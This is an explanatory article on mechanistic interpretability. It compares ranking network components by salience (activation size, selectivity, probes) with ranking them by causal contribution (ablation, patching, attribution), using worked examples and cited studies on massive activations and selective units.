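# Choosing which components of a neural network to intervene on: salience versus causal contribution

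## Components, interventions and two ways to rank them

Mechanistic interpretability is the branch of AI research in which researchers examine and alter the parts inside a neural network to learn how it computes its outputs. They mostly study transformers, the design behind today's language models. Training, rather than a programmer, determines what each part does, so researchers don't know this in advance. *Open Problems in Mechanistic Interpretability* (Sharkey, Chughtai and colleagues, 2025) describes two approaches. Researchers can start with a part and look for its role, or start with a role and look for the parts that fill it.

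Both are limited in practice by the number of parts. Llama 3.1 8B, an open-weight model from Meta that interpretability researchers often use, has 32 layers with 14,336 neurons each, or about 459,000 in total. Each neuron takes a separate value at every token (word or piece of a word) of the input. A researcher can study perhaps a few dozen neurons closely, and so must choose which few parts to intervene on for a given behaviour.

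The two basic ways to rank the candidates are by how much they stand out when the model runs and by how much altering them changes the output. The first takes much less compute, and the two rankings can differ greatly.

### The parts of a transformer

After the prompt "The parents", a competent model gives "are" a higher score than "is" as the next word, and after "The parent" it gives "is" the higher score. Both prompts belong to a subject–verb agreement benchmark. *Sparse Feature Circuits* (Marks, Rager and colleagues, 2024) adapted the benchmark from earlier data, and *Language Model Circuits Are Sparse in the Neuron Basis* (Arora, Wu and colleagues, 2026) used it again on Llama 3.1 8B.

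The model first turns each token into a vector, a list of a few thousand numbers. Every layer then adds something to that vector. Elhage, Nanda and colleagues (2021), in *A Mathematical Framework for Transformer Circuits*, call the running total the *residual stream*. If $r^{(i)}$ is the stream at some token after layer $i$, then

$$r^{(i)} = r^{(i-1)} + a^{(i)} + m^{(i)},$$

where $a^{(i)}$ is the output of the layer's attention block and $m^{(i)}$ the output of its other block, the multilayer perceptron or MLP. After the last layer the model converts the stream into *logits*, one raw score for each token in its vocabulary.

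An *attention head* is one of several units that run in parallel inside an attention block. It takes information from the streams of earlier tokens and adds it to the stream of the current one, and the block's output is the sum of its heads' outputs. In "The parents", the noun that determines the verb's form is already the last token, so the heads have little to do. In "The secretaries near the cars", another item from the benchmark, the subject's number has to get from "secretaries" to the end of the phrase, and only heads can move it there.

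In most of what follows, a *neuron* is a unit inside the MLP that processes one token at a time. It computes a single number, its activation, from the stream, then multiplies a fixed vector by that number and adds the result to the stream.

A *direction* is any vector in the space of activations, whether or not it lines up with a neuron. Subtracting the stream's average over many singular subjects from its average over many plural ones gives a candidate "plural" direction, and the projection of the stream onto it measures how strongly plurality is present at a given token. Elhage and colleagues point out that rotating the whole residual stream, together with the matrices that connect to it, would leave the model's behaviour unchanged. The stream's individual coordinates therefore have no special status.

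Networks appear to store more features than they have neurons, as overlapping directions (*superposition*), and one response is to learn a better set of directions. A *sparse autoencoder* (SAE) is a separate network that rewrites an activation vector $x$ as

$$x = \sum_i f_i(x)\,v_i + b + \varepsilon(x).$$

Each $v_i$ is a fixed direction from a large dictionary, $f_i(x)$ is the strength of that *SAE feature* on the current input, $b$ is a constant and $\varepsilon(x)$ is the part the autoencoder fails to reconstruct. Training pushes most of the $f_i$ to zero on any one input. On "parents", we would hope to find a few active features, including one for plural nouns. In the autoencoders that Marks and colleagues trained on Pythia-70M, a very small language model, $\varepsilon(x)$ accounted for 1 to 15% of the variance, and they kept it in their analysis as a separate component to intervene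 on.

All of these are *components*, parts of a network that a researcher can intervene on separately. Many studies count the same neuron or head at different tokens as separate components, which multiplies the number of candidates again.

### The margin and the interventions

We measure how much a component matters by its effect on some number. A common choice, and the default from here on, is the *margin*, the logit of the correct answer minus the logit of a chosen alternative, here logit("are") − logit("is"). Heimersheim and Nanda (2024), in *How to use and interpret activation patching*, trust it most among the usual measures. A component that raises "are" and "is" equally, because it promotes verbs in general, does not change the margin. The margin is also close to a linear function of the final residual stream, and since the stream is a sum, the margin is roughly a sum too.

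A neuron's direct share in that sum is its activation times the alignment of its output vector with the direction that separates "are" from "is". Suppose one neuron has activation 12 and alignment 0.01, and another has activation 1.5 and alignment 0.4. The first adds 0.12 to the margin and the second 0.6, five times as much from an eighth of the activation. Sixty faint neurons that each add 0.05 come to 3.0, more than either. (The numbers are invented, but nothing in the architecture rules them out.)

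The direct share leaves out a component's effect through later layers, which take the altered stream as input. Measuring the total effect requires changing the component's output, running the rest of the model, and measuring the change in the model's output. The interventions differ in the value they substitute for the component's output.

| Intervention | Value given to the component while the model runs on "The parents" |
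|---|---|
| Zero ablation | zero |
| Mean ablation | its average over a reference set of prompts |
| Resampling ablation | its value on an unrelated prompt |
| Activation patching | its value on a chosen comparison prompt, such as "The parent" |
| Steering | a multiple of its own value, a fixed value, or its value plus a chosen vector |

The names of these interventions vary across the literature. Heimersheim and Nanda, for example, treat resampling ablation as a form of activation patching. Wang, Variengien and colleagues (2022), in *Interpretability in the Wild*, found that setting activations to zero gave noisy results. They suggested that later parts of the network may rely on a component's average output as a constant. The network's task was to finish a sentence in which Mary and John go to a shop and John then hands a drink to somebody, so the right next word is "Mary". They instead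 replaced activations with averages over sentences that had three unrelated names, which kept the grammar but removed the information about who was who.

### Salience and causal contribution

*Salience* is how much a component stands out when one observes the network without intervening. The neuron with the largest activation on "parents" is salient, as is a neuron that fires almost only on plural nouns, or a direction along which activations vary widely. The simplest way to rank components by salience is to score each by the size of its activation and keep the top few. Zhang, Zhang and colleagues (2026) classify this as "magnitude analysis" in *Locate, Steer, and Improve*, a survey of the field. The method needs no extra training or gradients, but they recommend it only as a first screen because a large activation does not guarantee that the behaviour depends on it. For instance, a later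 layer may cancel it.

*Causal contribution* is how much a stated output measure changes when a researcher sets the component to a stated other value. For a measure $m$, a prompt $x$, a component $v$ and a replacement value $\tilde v$,

$$\Delta = m(x;\, v \leftarrow \tilde v) - m(x).$$

With the margin as the measure, a component that supports "are" on "The parents" gets a negative $\Delta$, because removing its support lowers the margin. Marks and colleagues illustrate the same formula on "The teacher", where "is" is correct, but they measure "are" against "is", so a helpful component gets a positive $\Delta$. Measuring $\Delta$ exactly takes roughly one run of the model per component and prompt, so researchers usually start from gradient-based estimates.

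A component's causal contribution always depends on the output measure, the distribution of prompts and the replacement value, so a claim like "neuron 4,038 is important for grammar" leaves out most of the necessary information. The neuron that promotes verbs in general contributes nothing to the margin but may contribute a lot to the probability of "are". A plural-noun neuron may contribute a lot when its replacement value comes from "The parent" and almost nothing when it comes from "The teachers". Heimersheim and Nanda stress that patching results don't support conclusions about prompts outside the distribution that produced them.

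The related word "saliency" has two older technical meanings, neither of which matches salience as defined above. In computer vision, Simonyan, Vedaldi and Zisserman used it in *Deep Inside Convolutional Networks* (2013) for a map of the input image in which each pixel's brightness is the size of the gradient of the class score with respect to that pixel. The textbook *Introduction to Computer Vision* (2026) still uses it that way. In pruning, which shrinks a network by deleting weights, the meaning is close to causal contribution. Le Cun, Denker and Solla, in *Optimal Brain Damage* (1989), defined a parameter's saliency as the change in the training objective that deleting it would cause, and estimated it from second derivatives. They explicitly contrasted this definition with the assumption that "magnitude equals saliency". On a digit-recognition network with 2,578 free parameters, deleting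 the parameters with the lowest saliency raised the error significantly less than deleting the smallest weights did.

### Circuits, faithfulness and completeness

A behaviour rarely depends on one component, so researchers usually need to select a set. A *circuit* is a subset of a network's components, with their connections, proposed as the mechanism of a behaviour. For the Mary-and-John task in GPT-2 small, Wang and colleagues proposed a circuit of 26 of the model's 144 attention heads.

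Two scores compare a circuit $C$ with the full model $M$. Write $m(C)$ for the average margin when everything outside $C$ is ablated, $m(M \setminus C)$ for the average margin when $C$ itself is ablated, and $m(\varnothing)$ for the margin when everything is. Then

$$\text{faithfulness} = \frac{m(C) - m(\varnothing)}{m(M) - m(\varnothing)}, \qquad \text{completeness} = \frac{m(M \setminus C) - m(\varnothing)}{m(M) - m(\varnothing)}.$$

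Faithfulness is the share of the behaviour that remains when only the circuit is kept, and its ideal value is 1. Completeness is the share that remains when the circuit is removed, so despite the name, its ideal value is 0.

Suppose the intact model has a margin of 4.0 and the fully ablated one 0.5. If the circuit alone gives 3.3, its faithfulness is 2.8/3.5, or 0.8. If the model without the circuit still reaches 1.9, completeness is 1.4/3.5, or 0.4. The two add up to more than 1, a sign that something outside the circuit duplicates part of what the circuit does. Wang and colleagues give the extreme case, an imaginary model with two identical sub-circuits, either of which is enough on its own. If the circuit includes only one of them, faithfulness and completeness are both 1, which is the worst completeness score unless the model improves without the circuit.

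Wang and colleagues originally measured faithfulness as a plain difference. Their circuit fell 0.46 short of the full model's margin of 3.56, so it kept 87% of it. Their completeness test was stricter than the ratio above. It required the circuit and the model to stay close no matter which part of the circuit one removes from both. The circuit's 26 heads have about 67 million subsets, so they could only test a sample. *Rethinking Circuit Completeness in Language Models* (2025) follows other work and instead removes the whole circuit once. Marks and colleagues added the normalisation, and Arora and colleagues adopted it.

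Some papers use other formulas for faithfulness. *Sparse Transformer* (2026), for example, divides the correct word's probability under the circuit by its probability under the full model, without subtracting a baseline. Dividing the margins in the example this way would give an empty circuit a faithfulness score of 0.125, rather than the 0 given by the normalised formula. Scores from different papers are comparable only if the papers use the same formula, output measure and kind of ablation.

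### Three aims that need different selections

Researchers pick components to explain a behaviour, detect a concept, or change the model's output. Recent evidence suggests that a single selection does not serve all three purposes.

An explanation needs a set of components that is both faithful and complete, including those that make the right answer less likely. Wang and colleagues found two such attention heads. For subject–verb agreement, Arora and colleagues got near-perfect scores on both measures with about 200 neurons.

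Changing the output can take far less. The same team gave a chat-tuned version of the model 50 questions of the form "What is the capital of the state containing Dallas?" and multiplied a single neuron's activation by factors between 0 and 2, which changed the top answer from the capital to the state in most cases. But a component that helps explain an output can still be a poor target for intervention. On the Dallas question, steering a whole group of neurons associated with the concept "state" did not change the top answer, although each had a high attribution score (a gradient-based estimate of its effect).

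The gap between salience and causal contribution is widest for detection, which requires only that a component's activation track a concept. *Perfect Detection, Failed Control* (2026) reports a direction that separates invented names from real ones without error from layer 5 onwards. Steering the model along that direction barely changed whether it made things up. Steering along a different direction, tied to refusal, did change the behaviour, though that direction was a weak detector. The cosine between the detection and intervention directions was only 0.12 to 0.20 across four models, where 1 means the same direction and 0 means no relation.

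*Read-Best Is Not Steer-Best* (2026) found that, in the multimodal models it examined, steering generally works best at an earlier layer than the one where a concept is easiest to read, though in one of them, MiniCPM, it works best at a late layer. *Representation Without Control* (2026) found that steering failed for a concept that could be read from the activations of Gemma, a Google model. Reversing the sign of the push did not reverse the effect, so the failure is unlikely to be due to too weak a push. That study covers only one psychological effect and numeric answers, so it is unclear how far the result extends. Still, the three papers used different concepts and models, and all suggest that success at detection is poor evidence that a component is a good place to intervene.

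Once the aim is settled, the remaining decisions follow a fairly fixed order. Researchers first decide what counts as a component, then which prompts to compare and what value to substitute, because scores are meaningless until those choices are made. They then score the components, usually by estimating the effect of every candidate with a fast approximation and measuring the top candidates directly. Choosing a set is a separate step because effects can overlap or cancel, so the components with the highest individual scores may work poorly together. Steering also has its own requirements. The final step is to test the chosen set on prompts that weren't used to select it. Most of these steps would be unnecessary if the components that stand out were also the ones with the largest causal effect.

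## Why the most active components are often the wrong choice

Suppose we change a neuron's activation on some prompt from $a$ to $\tilde a$. If the two values are close, the margin $m$ changes by roughly

$$\Delta \approx (\tilde a - a)\,\frac{\partial m}{\partial a},$$

which is the change in activation times the sensitivity of the margin to that activation. This is a first-order Taylor expansion. For a component whose activation is a vector, such as an attention head, the product becomes a dot product. *Attribution Patching Outperforms Automated Circuit Discovery* (2023) applies the same expansion to the connections between components. Guo, Li and Chen (2026), in *What Do Sparse Autoencoder Feature Discovery Scores Identify?*, argue that its average over prompts is the right quantity to estimate when choosing SAE features to intervene on.

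The size of $a$ alone doesn't determine either factor. The change also depends on the replacement value, and the sensitivity depends on the weights between the neuron and the output and on the activity of the other components. Ranking neurons by activation size comes closest to ranking them by estimated effect under zero ablation, where the change is $-a$. The two rankings are then the same if the margin is equally sensitive to every neuron.

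*Modular Cognitive Architecture Emerges in Large Language Models* (Han, Andreas and colleagues, 2026) illustrates the two factors with another subject–verb agreement pair, "The keys on the table" and "The key on the table". Many neurons may respond differently to "keys" and "key" without affecting the verb, so they have a large change but almost no sensitivity. A neuron that strongly affects the verb but takes the same value on both prompts has high sensitivity but no change. A neuron needs both to get a high score.

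### A worked example with thirteen neurons

In this invented model, the margin is a weighted sum of thirteen activations, so the formula is exact and each neuron's sensitivity is its weight.

| Neuron | Activation on the prompt | Activation on the comparison prompt | Weight on the margin | Share of the margin on the prompt | Share on the comparison prompt |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 40 | 40 | 0.05 | 2.0 | 2.0 |
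| B | 3 | 0 | 0.8 | 2.4 | 0 |
| C | 12 | 2 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Ten small neurons, each | 0.5 | 0 | 0.4 | 0.2 | 0 |
| Total | | | | 6.4 | 2.0 |

The margin falls from 6.4 to 2.0 between the prompts, leaving a drop of 4.4 to explain. Four ways of scoring the neurons rank them in four different orders.

| Score | A | B | C | Each small neuron | Top two |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Activation | 40 | 3 | 12 | 0.5 | A, C |
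| Change in activation | 0 | 3 | 10 | 0.5 | C, B |
| Fall in the margin under zero ablation | 2.0 | 2.4 | 0 | 0.2 | B, A |
| Fall in the margin under patching | 0 | 2.4 | 0 | 0.2 | B, any small neuron |

If we can study only two neurons and choose them by activation size, we pick A and C. Patching both from the comparison prompt leaves the margin at exactly 6.4, because A has the same value on both prompts and C has no weight on the margin. Patching B alone removes 2.4 of the 4.4.

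Scoring neurons by change in activation rules out A but ranks C first, because C's activation changes most between the prompts. A researcher who looked only at activations would probably conclude that C causes the behaviour.

Zero ablation and patching give different results for A, and both are correct. A adds 2.0 to the margin on each prompt, so removing it lowers the margin by 2.0, but it isn't the reason the two margins differ. Mean ablation would give the same result as patching here, since A's average over the two prompts is also 40.

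The ten small neurons supply the remaining 2.0, which is 45% of the difference. Each accounts for less than 5%, and their activations are the lowest in the model, so even someone who scores every neuron by patching could easily stop after B. Scores for single components can't show the neurons' combined effect, so components have to be chosen as a set.

We know A's weight only because the table lists it. A second model could give A no weight and add a constant 2.0 to the margin instead. It would have the same activations and margins as the original on both prompts. Setting A to zero would lower the margin from 6.4 to 4.4 in the original model but leave it at 6.4 in the second.

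Guo and colleagues prove a general version of this for a broad class of models. If an intervention moves the activations, on average, in a direction outside their natural variation, no statistic computed from activations and outputs determines the size or even the sign of its first-order effect. The result applies to correlations and probe coefficients as well as activation size. Gradients provide the missing information, and anyone with the model's weights can compute them.

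### Comparisons in trained models

In trained models, which aren't linear, a component's activity can also be a poor guide to its effect. The best-known comparison is in *Scaling Monosemanticity* (Templeton, Conerly et al., 2024). The Anthropic team trained sparse autoencoders on the residual stream halfway through Claude 3 Sonnet, then a production model. They gave the model the prompt "The capital of the state where Kobe Bryant played basketball is". The answer is Sacramento, because Bryant played for the Los Angeles Lakers. For the margin, they compared "Sacramento" with "Albany", the model's most likely wrong answer among single-token capitals.

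They then set each active feature to zero, one at a time, to measure its actual effect. The five features with the largest effects correspond to Kobe Bryant, California, capitals, Los Angeles and the Lakers, which are roughly the intermediate steps a person would go through. The Lakers feature ranked 70th by activity across the prompt, the California feature 97th and the Los Angeles feature 162nd. Only three of the ten most active features were among the ten with the largest effects.

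The team also scored each feature by its attribution, which is the formula above with zero as the replacement value. Eight of the ten features with the highest attribution were also among the ten with the largest ablation effects. The correlation between attribution and ablation effect was 0.8 across all active features in their case studies.

A second question about Bryant helps separate features that affect the answer from features that merely fit the topic. The question was which team is the biggest rival of Bryant's team, and the answer is the Boston Celtics. The Bryant and Lakers features again had the largest effects. The California and Los Angeles features now had little effect, as one would expect, because the team's rival doesn't depend on the state.

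Templeton and colleagues warn that the Sacramento prompt is "somewhat cherry-picked". With other baseline tokens, attribution and ablation sometimes identified features broadly related to trivia or geography. On some other prompts, the features mostly reflected the input or the output and showed no interesting intermediate steps. The main implication is that we should expect such a readable chain of features less often. But the counts of three and eight also come from this one prompt and one layer, so we can't infer from them how large the gap usually is.

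Another of the team's examples shows more clearly what the most active features respond to. The prompt quotes John saying that he wants to be alone and then asks how he feels. Attribution and ablation both ranked a feature for needing time alone and a feature for sadness as the top two for "sad" over "happy". Several of the features with the highest average activation fired on the token that marks the start of the text. Once the team ignored those, the feature for needing time alone came first, but the next two fired on "be" in "want to be" and on the word "alone". Those two features describe the text accurately but do little to explain the answer.

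Guo and colleagues give a similar case in Gemma-2-9B. After "In Turkey, people commonly speak", the model gives "Turkish" a probability of 0.349. A statistical method called FDFI, which ranks features by how their activations vary with the answer across prompts, put one SAE feature first and another 23rd. Zeroing the top feature altered the model's activations four times as much as zeroing the 23rd, but barely changed the probability. Zeroing the 23rd raised the probability to 0.403, so that feature had been making the correct answer less likely. They picked the example after seeing their main results, using a rule that required attribution to do better than FDFI, so it only illustrates that this can happen.

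Their broader comparison, which covers eleven tasks and four models from GPT-2 to Llama 3.1 8B, is more convincing. For each task, they used different methods to choose up to ten features, then ablated each set on prompts not used to choose the features. Sets chosen by attribution had larger effects than sets chosen by correlation, rank tests or probe coefficients in every combination of model and task. The advantage remained after they adjusted for how far each ablation moved the activations, so it doesn't come simply from attribution picking larger features. FDFI did better than the other alternatives, and its average effect was larger than attribution's in one of the four models, Gemma-2-2B. All of these alternatives to attribution rely on observation without intervention, though none selects features by raw activation size.

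Activation size can also hide whether a component helps or hurts. Melander, Alaoui and colleagues (2026), in *Causal Interpretation of Neural Network Computations with Contribution Decomposition*, studied ResNet-50, a network that classifies images. Its activations can't be negative, but a strongly active channel (a group of units that detect the same pattern across the image) can still lower the score of the right class. They found that contributions were concentrated in fewer channels than activations at every layer they examined. They also needed to remove fewer channels to destroy the network's ability to recognize a class when they chose the channels from patterns of contributions rather than patterns of activations.

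Han and colleagues tested the formula on six large language models with 24 to 123 billion parameters. They scored every neuron on 46 tasks and kept the top 0.1% of those that supported the correct answer, or between 1,311 and 2,523 neurons per model. They then took the neurons selected for one task and replaced their activations with those from a version of another task's problem, changed so that a different answer was correct. Accuracy fell by an average of 25.9% when the two tasks belonged to the same domain, such as language or physical reasoning, and by 2.5% when they didn't. This shows that the score finds neurons with specific effects, but the experiment only compared tasks with each other, so it doesn't show how much better the score works than activation size.

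### Massive activations

Neuron A's activation was large and constant, and the neuron was moderately important. Trained language models contain activations that are far larger, nearly as constant and sometimes essential, which makes them harder to dismiss as noise.

*Massive Activations in Large Language Models* (Sun, Chen and colleagues, 2024) reports that a few coordinates of the residual stream take values up to 100,000 times larger than others. In Meta's LLaMA2-7B, the largest reached about 2,600 at a layer where the median was 0.2. These massive activations always occurred in the same two coordinates, and only at the first token and the first full stop or line break, so each text had at most four. Across 100 texts, the standard deviation of the largest one was only about 5% of its mean.

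A list of the most active coordinates would therefore start with the same two for a question about verbs as for a question about basketball. Interventions show that the model nevertheless needs these values. Setting the four values to zero at the layer where they first appear cut the model's average accuracy on five benchmarks from 69% to 37% and made its perplexity (a measure of how badly it predicts text) too large to compute. Zeroing the same number of median-sized values did no harm. Setting the massive values to their averages also changed almost nothing, so the model barely uses how they vary from one text to the next.

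When the stream contains a massive activation, the next block receives nearly the same input whatever the rest of the stream contains, because the normalisation step before each block rescales the stream to a fixed length. For example, if a stream has only two coordinates, 2,500 and 1, rescaling it to length 1 turns the second coordinate into 0.0004. If the second coordinate were 3, it would become 0.0012, which is still close to zero. *The Spike, the Sparse and the Sink* (Sun, Canziani and colleagues, 2026) therefore describes massive activations as implicit parameters. They act like a learned constant, although the model recomputes them on every run.

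The first-order formula fails badly in the same example. From the gradient at the original values, we would predict that zeroing the large coordinate raises the rescaled small one from 0.0004 to 0.0008, but it actually rises to 1. A massive activation can therefore get a tiny attribution score for zero ablation even when removing it makes the whole model fail. Gradient estimates are much more reliable for smaller changes.

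Sun, Canziani and colleagues also traced where massive activations come from. One or two early blocks add them to the residual stream. In LLaMA2-7B, the MLP of the second layer does this. They persist because later blocks typically add values 100 to 1,000 times smaller. Near the end, one or a few blocks cancel them by adding values of about the same size and opposite sign. In the same study, a different arrangement of the normalisation steps suppressed massive activations without making the model worse at predicting text. So transformers can work without them, even though particular trained models depend on them.

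A value of quite ordinary size sets off the early block. Mao, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *Massive Activation Gating Channel in Large Language Models*, found that a single coordinate of the MLP's input controls it. In LLaMA-3.2-1B this is coordinate 894, which averages about 8.8 on the tokens concerned, while the outputs reach about 400. When they fed the MLP random vectors, massive activations appeared if the largest value was in coordinate 894, but not if they moved it to coordinate 0 or 1742. The finding held in six models, though the coordinate's position differs between them. The results also undercut part of the earlier explanation, the assumption that the MLP's activation function leaves its input almost unchanged on these tokens, because this was approximately true in only one of the six.

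In *A Refined Analysis of Massive Activations in LLMs*, Owen, Chowdhury and colleagues (2025) repeated the zero and mean interventions on many more models. Zeroing caused the collapse in many of them, but not all. These are some of their perplexities on Wikipedia text, where lower is better.

| Model | Unchanged | Massive activations set to zero | Massive activations set to their mean |
|---|---|---|---|
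| Mistral-7B | 4.99 | about 26 million | 4.99 |
| LLaMA-2-7B | 5.13 | 8,977 | 5.13 |
| Falcon-7B | 10.89 | 109.65 | 10.89 |
| Gemma-2-2B | 8.05 | 101.73 | 8.05 |
| Gemma-2-9B | 6.38 | 7.09 | 6.38 |
| Phi-4 | 6.08 | 6.23 | 6.08 |

The two Gemma-2 models respond very differently to the removal of their massive activations, even though they belong to the same family. Owen and colleagues found no clear indicator of which massive activations can be removed without harming a model. They found a weak tendency for removal to do more damage when the values rise and fall abruptly with depth, but they report exceptions. So size doesn't reliably predict the effect of removal, even among the most extreme values in a network.

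A component can be vital to the model as a whole without helping to explain why it predicted "are" rather than "is". For a researcher studying one behaviour, two of the scores in the thirteen-neuron example can therefore give massive activations too high a rank. These activations rank first by activation, and in models like LLaMA-2-7B they can also rank first by measured zero ablation, because zeroing them breaks the model and it then gets almost every task wrong. Activation patching between two similar prompts largely avoids this problem, since massive activations have nearly the same values on both prompts and swapping them changes very little.

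### What activation size is good for

Researchers can measure activation size in one run of the model without choosing an output measure, so they can use it before they decide which behaviour to explain. Templeton and colleagues often used it to search for features. On the word "Bridge" in "The Golden Gate Bridge", the five most active features responded to the bridge itself, the word "bridge" in several languages, phrases containing "Golden Gate", the names of specific bridges, and famous landmarks. This list is useful for finding out what the model represents. But the team also found that the most active features often reflect punctuation, syntax or particular words. To filter those out, they looked for features that were active on a set of related prompts and inactive on contrasting ones.

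Removing an inactive component has no effect, because its activation is already zero. This leaves far fewer SAE features to test. The smallest of the team's three autoencoders had about a million features, and on average fewer than 300 were active on a given token.

Ignoring inactive components is safe only for zero ablation. In the thirteen-neuron example, neuron B is inactive on the comparison prompt, but setting it to 3 there would raise the margin by 2.4. A researcher who plans to patch should keep every component that is active on either prompt.

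Activation size may give some further information about causal effect among components of the same kind. *Are Single-Token Sparse Autoencoder Features Causally Necessary?* (2026) examines SAE features in Gemma-2-2B that respond to one particular token, such as "et", and compares each with five other features of similar activation size at the same positions. Ablating the single-token features damaged the logits more, so their effect can't come from size alone. The gap appeared even in the quarter of cases with the smallest activations, and it was wider in the quarter with the largest.

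Research on pruning went through a similar debate over the size of weights. Le Cun and colleagues accepted that, other things being equal, deleting a small weight does the least harm. On their digit-recognition network, deleting weights at random did so much worse than deleting the smallest ones that the results wouldn't fit on the same graph. They improved on deletion by size by also accounting for the curvature of the error. They estimated the effect of deleting a weight $u$ as $\tfrac{1}{2}h u^2$, where $h$ is the curvature of the error with respect to that weight. This is the second-order term; they dropped the first-order term because the error is near a minimum at the end of training, so its gradient is close to zero. In *Second order derivatives for network pruning*, Hassibi and Stork (1992) also included the second derivatives for pairs of weights. They reported that both deletion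 by size and the method of Le Cun's team "often remove the wrong weights".

Some researchers improve on activation size while still avoiding gradients. *Targeted Interpretable Safety Neuron Enhancement for Multilingual Vision-Language Large Models* (2026) multiplies each neuron's activation by the length of its output vector, which measures how much the neuron adds to the residual stream. The stated reasons are that gradients can be noisy and that the score doesn't depend on a particular target response. This independence is also a limitation, because a long output vector may point in a direction unrelated to the margin, so Neuron C could still rank near the top.

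Avoiding gradients also saves little compute. *AtP* (Kramár, Lieberum and colleagues, 2024) reports that the change-times-sensitivity score takes two forward passes and one backward pass per pair of prompts, which cover every component at once. If you already have an output measure and a comparison prompt, ranking by activation size saves one forward and one backward pass per pair.

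## What selectivity, probe accuracy and variance do and do not show

Researchers who choose components by observation often use more refined scores than activation size. They measure how differently a component responds to two classes of input, how well a simple classifier can read a concept from it, or how much of the variation in activations a concept explains. These scores relate a component to a particular concept, so they can distinguish a neuron that responds to plural nouns from one that is always active. But they only describe how activations change with the input. A component's effect also depends on how sensitive the output is to its activation, which none of these scores measures.

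### The selectivity index

Morcos, Barrett and colleagues (2018), in *On the Importance of Single Directions for Generalization*, adapted a measure of selectivity from neuroscience. For a unit whose activations can't be negative,

$$\text{selectivity} = \frac{\mu_{\max} - \mu_{-\max}}{\mu_{\max} + \mu_{-\max}},$$

where $\mu_{\max}$ is the unit's average activation on the class it responds to most and $\mu_{-\max}$ is its average over all other classes. The index is 0 if the unit responds equally to every class and 1 if it responds to only one. Because it is a ratio, a unit that averages 0.06 on one class and 0.02 on the rest gets the same 0.5 as a unit that averages 6 and 2. A unit with a little information about every class gets a low score.

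To apply the index to the thirteen-neuron example, we treat the two prompts as two classes. Neuron B and the ten small neurons score 1, C scores 0.71 and A scores 0. This ranking is much better than the one by activation size, which put the ten small neurons last. But C ranks below them only because it is slightly active on the comparison prompt. If its activation there were 0 instead of 2, it would also score 1, even though it has no weight on the margin.

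### The dispute over selective units

Morcos and colleagues tested whether selective units matter in three image classifiers: one for handwritten digits, one for small photos in ten classes (CIFAR-10), and one for photos in 1,000 classes (ImageNet). They set one unit at a time to zero and measured how much the test loss rose. In the two photo classifiers, each unit was a whole channel.

In the digit network, the rank correlation between a unit's selectivity and the damage from removing it was only 0.095, where 1 means the same order and 0 means no relation. In the CIFAR-10 network it was −0.428, so more selective units tended to matter less. Depth may explain part of this negative correlation, because units in later layers were more selective and removing them did less damage. When the team analysed each layer separately, most of the negative relationship came from the early layers, and the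 later ones showed none.

This is good evidence against using class selectivity to find the units that matter most for average performance. The result doesn't seem to depend on the selectivity formula, because the team got similar results with mutual information, which also counts the information a unit carries about several classes. They suggested that highly selective units might even harm a network. They didn't measure selectivity for simpler features, such as edges, and said it was unclear whether the result would extend to them.

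In *Revisiting the Importance of Individual Units in CNNs via Ablation*, Zhou, Sun and colleagues (2018) confirmed the result for overall accuracy but argued that this average hides a unit's effect on individual classes. In a network that sorted photos into 365 kinds of place, removing a unit that responded to beds lowered overall accuracy from 50.6% to 50.4%, but it lowered accuracy on youth hostels by 23 percentage points and on bedrooms by 15. Overall accuracy is an average over the classes, so a 23-point loss in one of 365 classes lowers it by only 0.06 points.

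Removing a single unit from the last convolutional layer lowered accuracy on at least one class by over 10 points for more than half of the units. The largest drop among 365 classes will look big even for a meaningless intervention, so the team also removed random directions, each a mixture of all the units in the layer. This lowered accuracy on the worst-hit class less than removing single units did. A classifier given only each unit's selectivity for every class predicted the worst-hit class 38% of the time in networks it wasn't trained on, compared with less than 1% for random guessing.

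Selectivity is still a weak predictor of damage. *Analyzing biological and artificial neural networks* (Barrett, Morcos and Macke, 2018) reports that its correlation with the loss in the worst-affected class has a magnitude of about 0.22, or roughly 5% of the variation. Some highly selective units were critical for a class, but many were unimportant. The two sides mostly agreed on the facts but disagreed about which output measure to use.

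Leavitt and Morcos (2020), in *Selectivity Considered Harmful*, point out another weakness of removing one unit at a time. If several units carry the same information, removing any one of them does little, even if the network depends heavily on that information. They note that Amjad and colleagues also found no benefit from selectivity when they removed single units, but found signs of a benefit when they removed many units together.

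Leavitt and Morcos therefore changed how the networks learned. They trained image classifiers with

$$\text{loss} = \text{classification loss} - \alpha\,\mu_{SI},$$

where $\mu_{SI}$ is the average selectivity index across the network. A negative $\alpha$ penalises selectivity and a positive one rewards it. In an 18-layer network, a moderate penalty cut average selectivity from 0.35 to 0.22 and raised accuracy from 51.6% to 53.6%. With selectivity down to 0.12, accuracy was about the same as without the penalty, and it fell once selectivity dropped below about 0.10. In a CIFAR-10 network they reduced selectivity about twentyfold at a cost of around two points. Rewarding selectivity lowered accuracy in the 18-layer network even at the smallest strength they tried.

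A network could avoid the penalty by spreading a selective signal over several units, so that no single unit shows it. To check, the team searched each layer for the weighted combination of units with the highest selectivity. That maximum also fell, so the penalty did more than hide the signal. However, it barely fell in the last two convolutional layers.

The experiment shows that these image classifiers don't need highly selective units. An ordinary network may still use the selective units it has, because a network trained under the penalty could learn a different solution.

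Hayne, Suresh and colleagues (2022), in *Much Easier Said Than Done*, removed groups of units from ordinary networks. For each image class, they sorted the units of a layer into four bands by selectivity, defined as average activation on that class minus average activation on other classes. They then split each band into four by average activity, which gave sixteen groups of equal size. They removed one group at a time and counted how many places the correct class fell in the network's ranking of possible answers.

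In all four networks, removing the group that was both most selective and most active did the most damage. In one layer of AlexNet, an early image classifier, removing it lowered the rank of "bookcase" by nearly 300 places. Removing neighbouring groups had far less effect. The pattern was clearest in AlexNet and VGG16, while in ResNet101 and MobileNetV2 some other groups mattered as well.

Selectivity can help find important units, but it works better in combination with activity. Activity probably helps partly because zero ablation changes the most active units the most. Hayne and colleagues didn't test other replacement values, and activity might matter less if each unit were instead set to its activation on an image of another class.

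Results on early language models were also mixed. Leavitt and Morcos (2020), in *Towards falsifiable interpretability research*, cite Dalvi and colleagues, who found that removing units selective for linguistic features did more damage than removing less selective ones. They also cite Donnelly and Roegiest, who removed a well-known "sentiment neuron" and found that the network still labeled sentiment almost as well as before.

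### What a probe can read

A *probe* is a simple classifier that researchers train on a network's activations to predict a concept. For example, a probe might use the output of one attention head on "The secretaries near the cars" to predict whether the subject is plural. According to *Interpreting Encoding and Decoding Models* (2018), a review of similar methods in neuroscience, success with a linear probe indicates that a downstream neuron could read out the same information if it received enough of the same activations.

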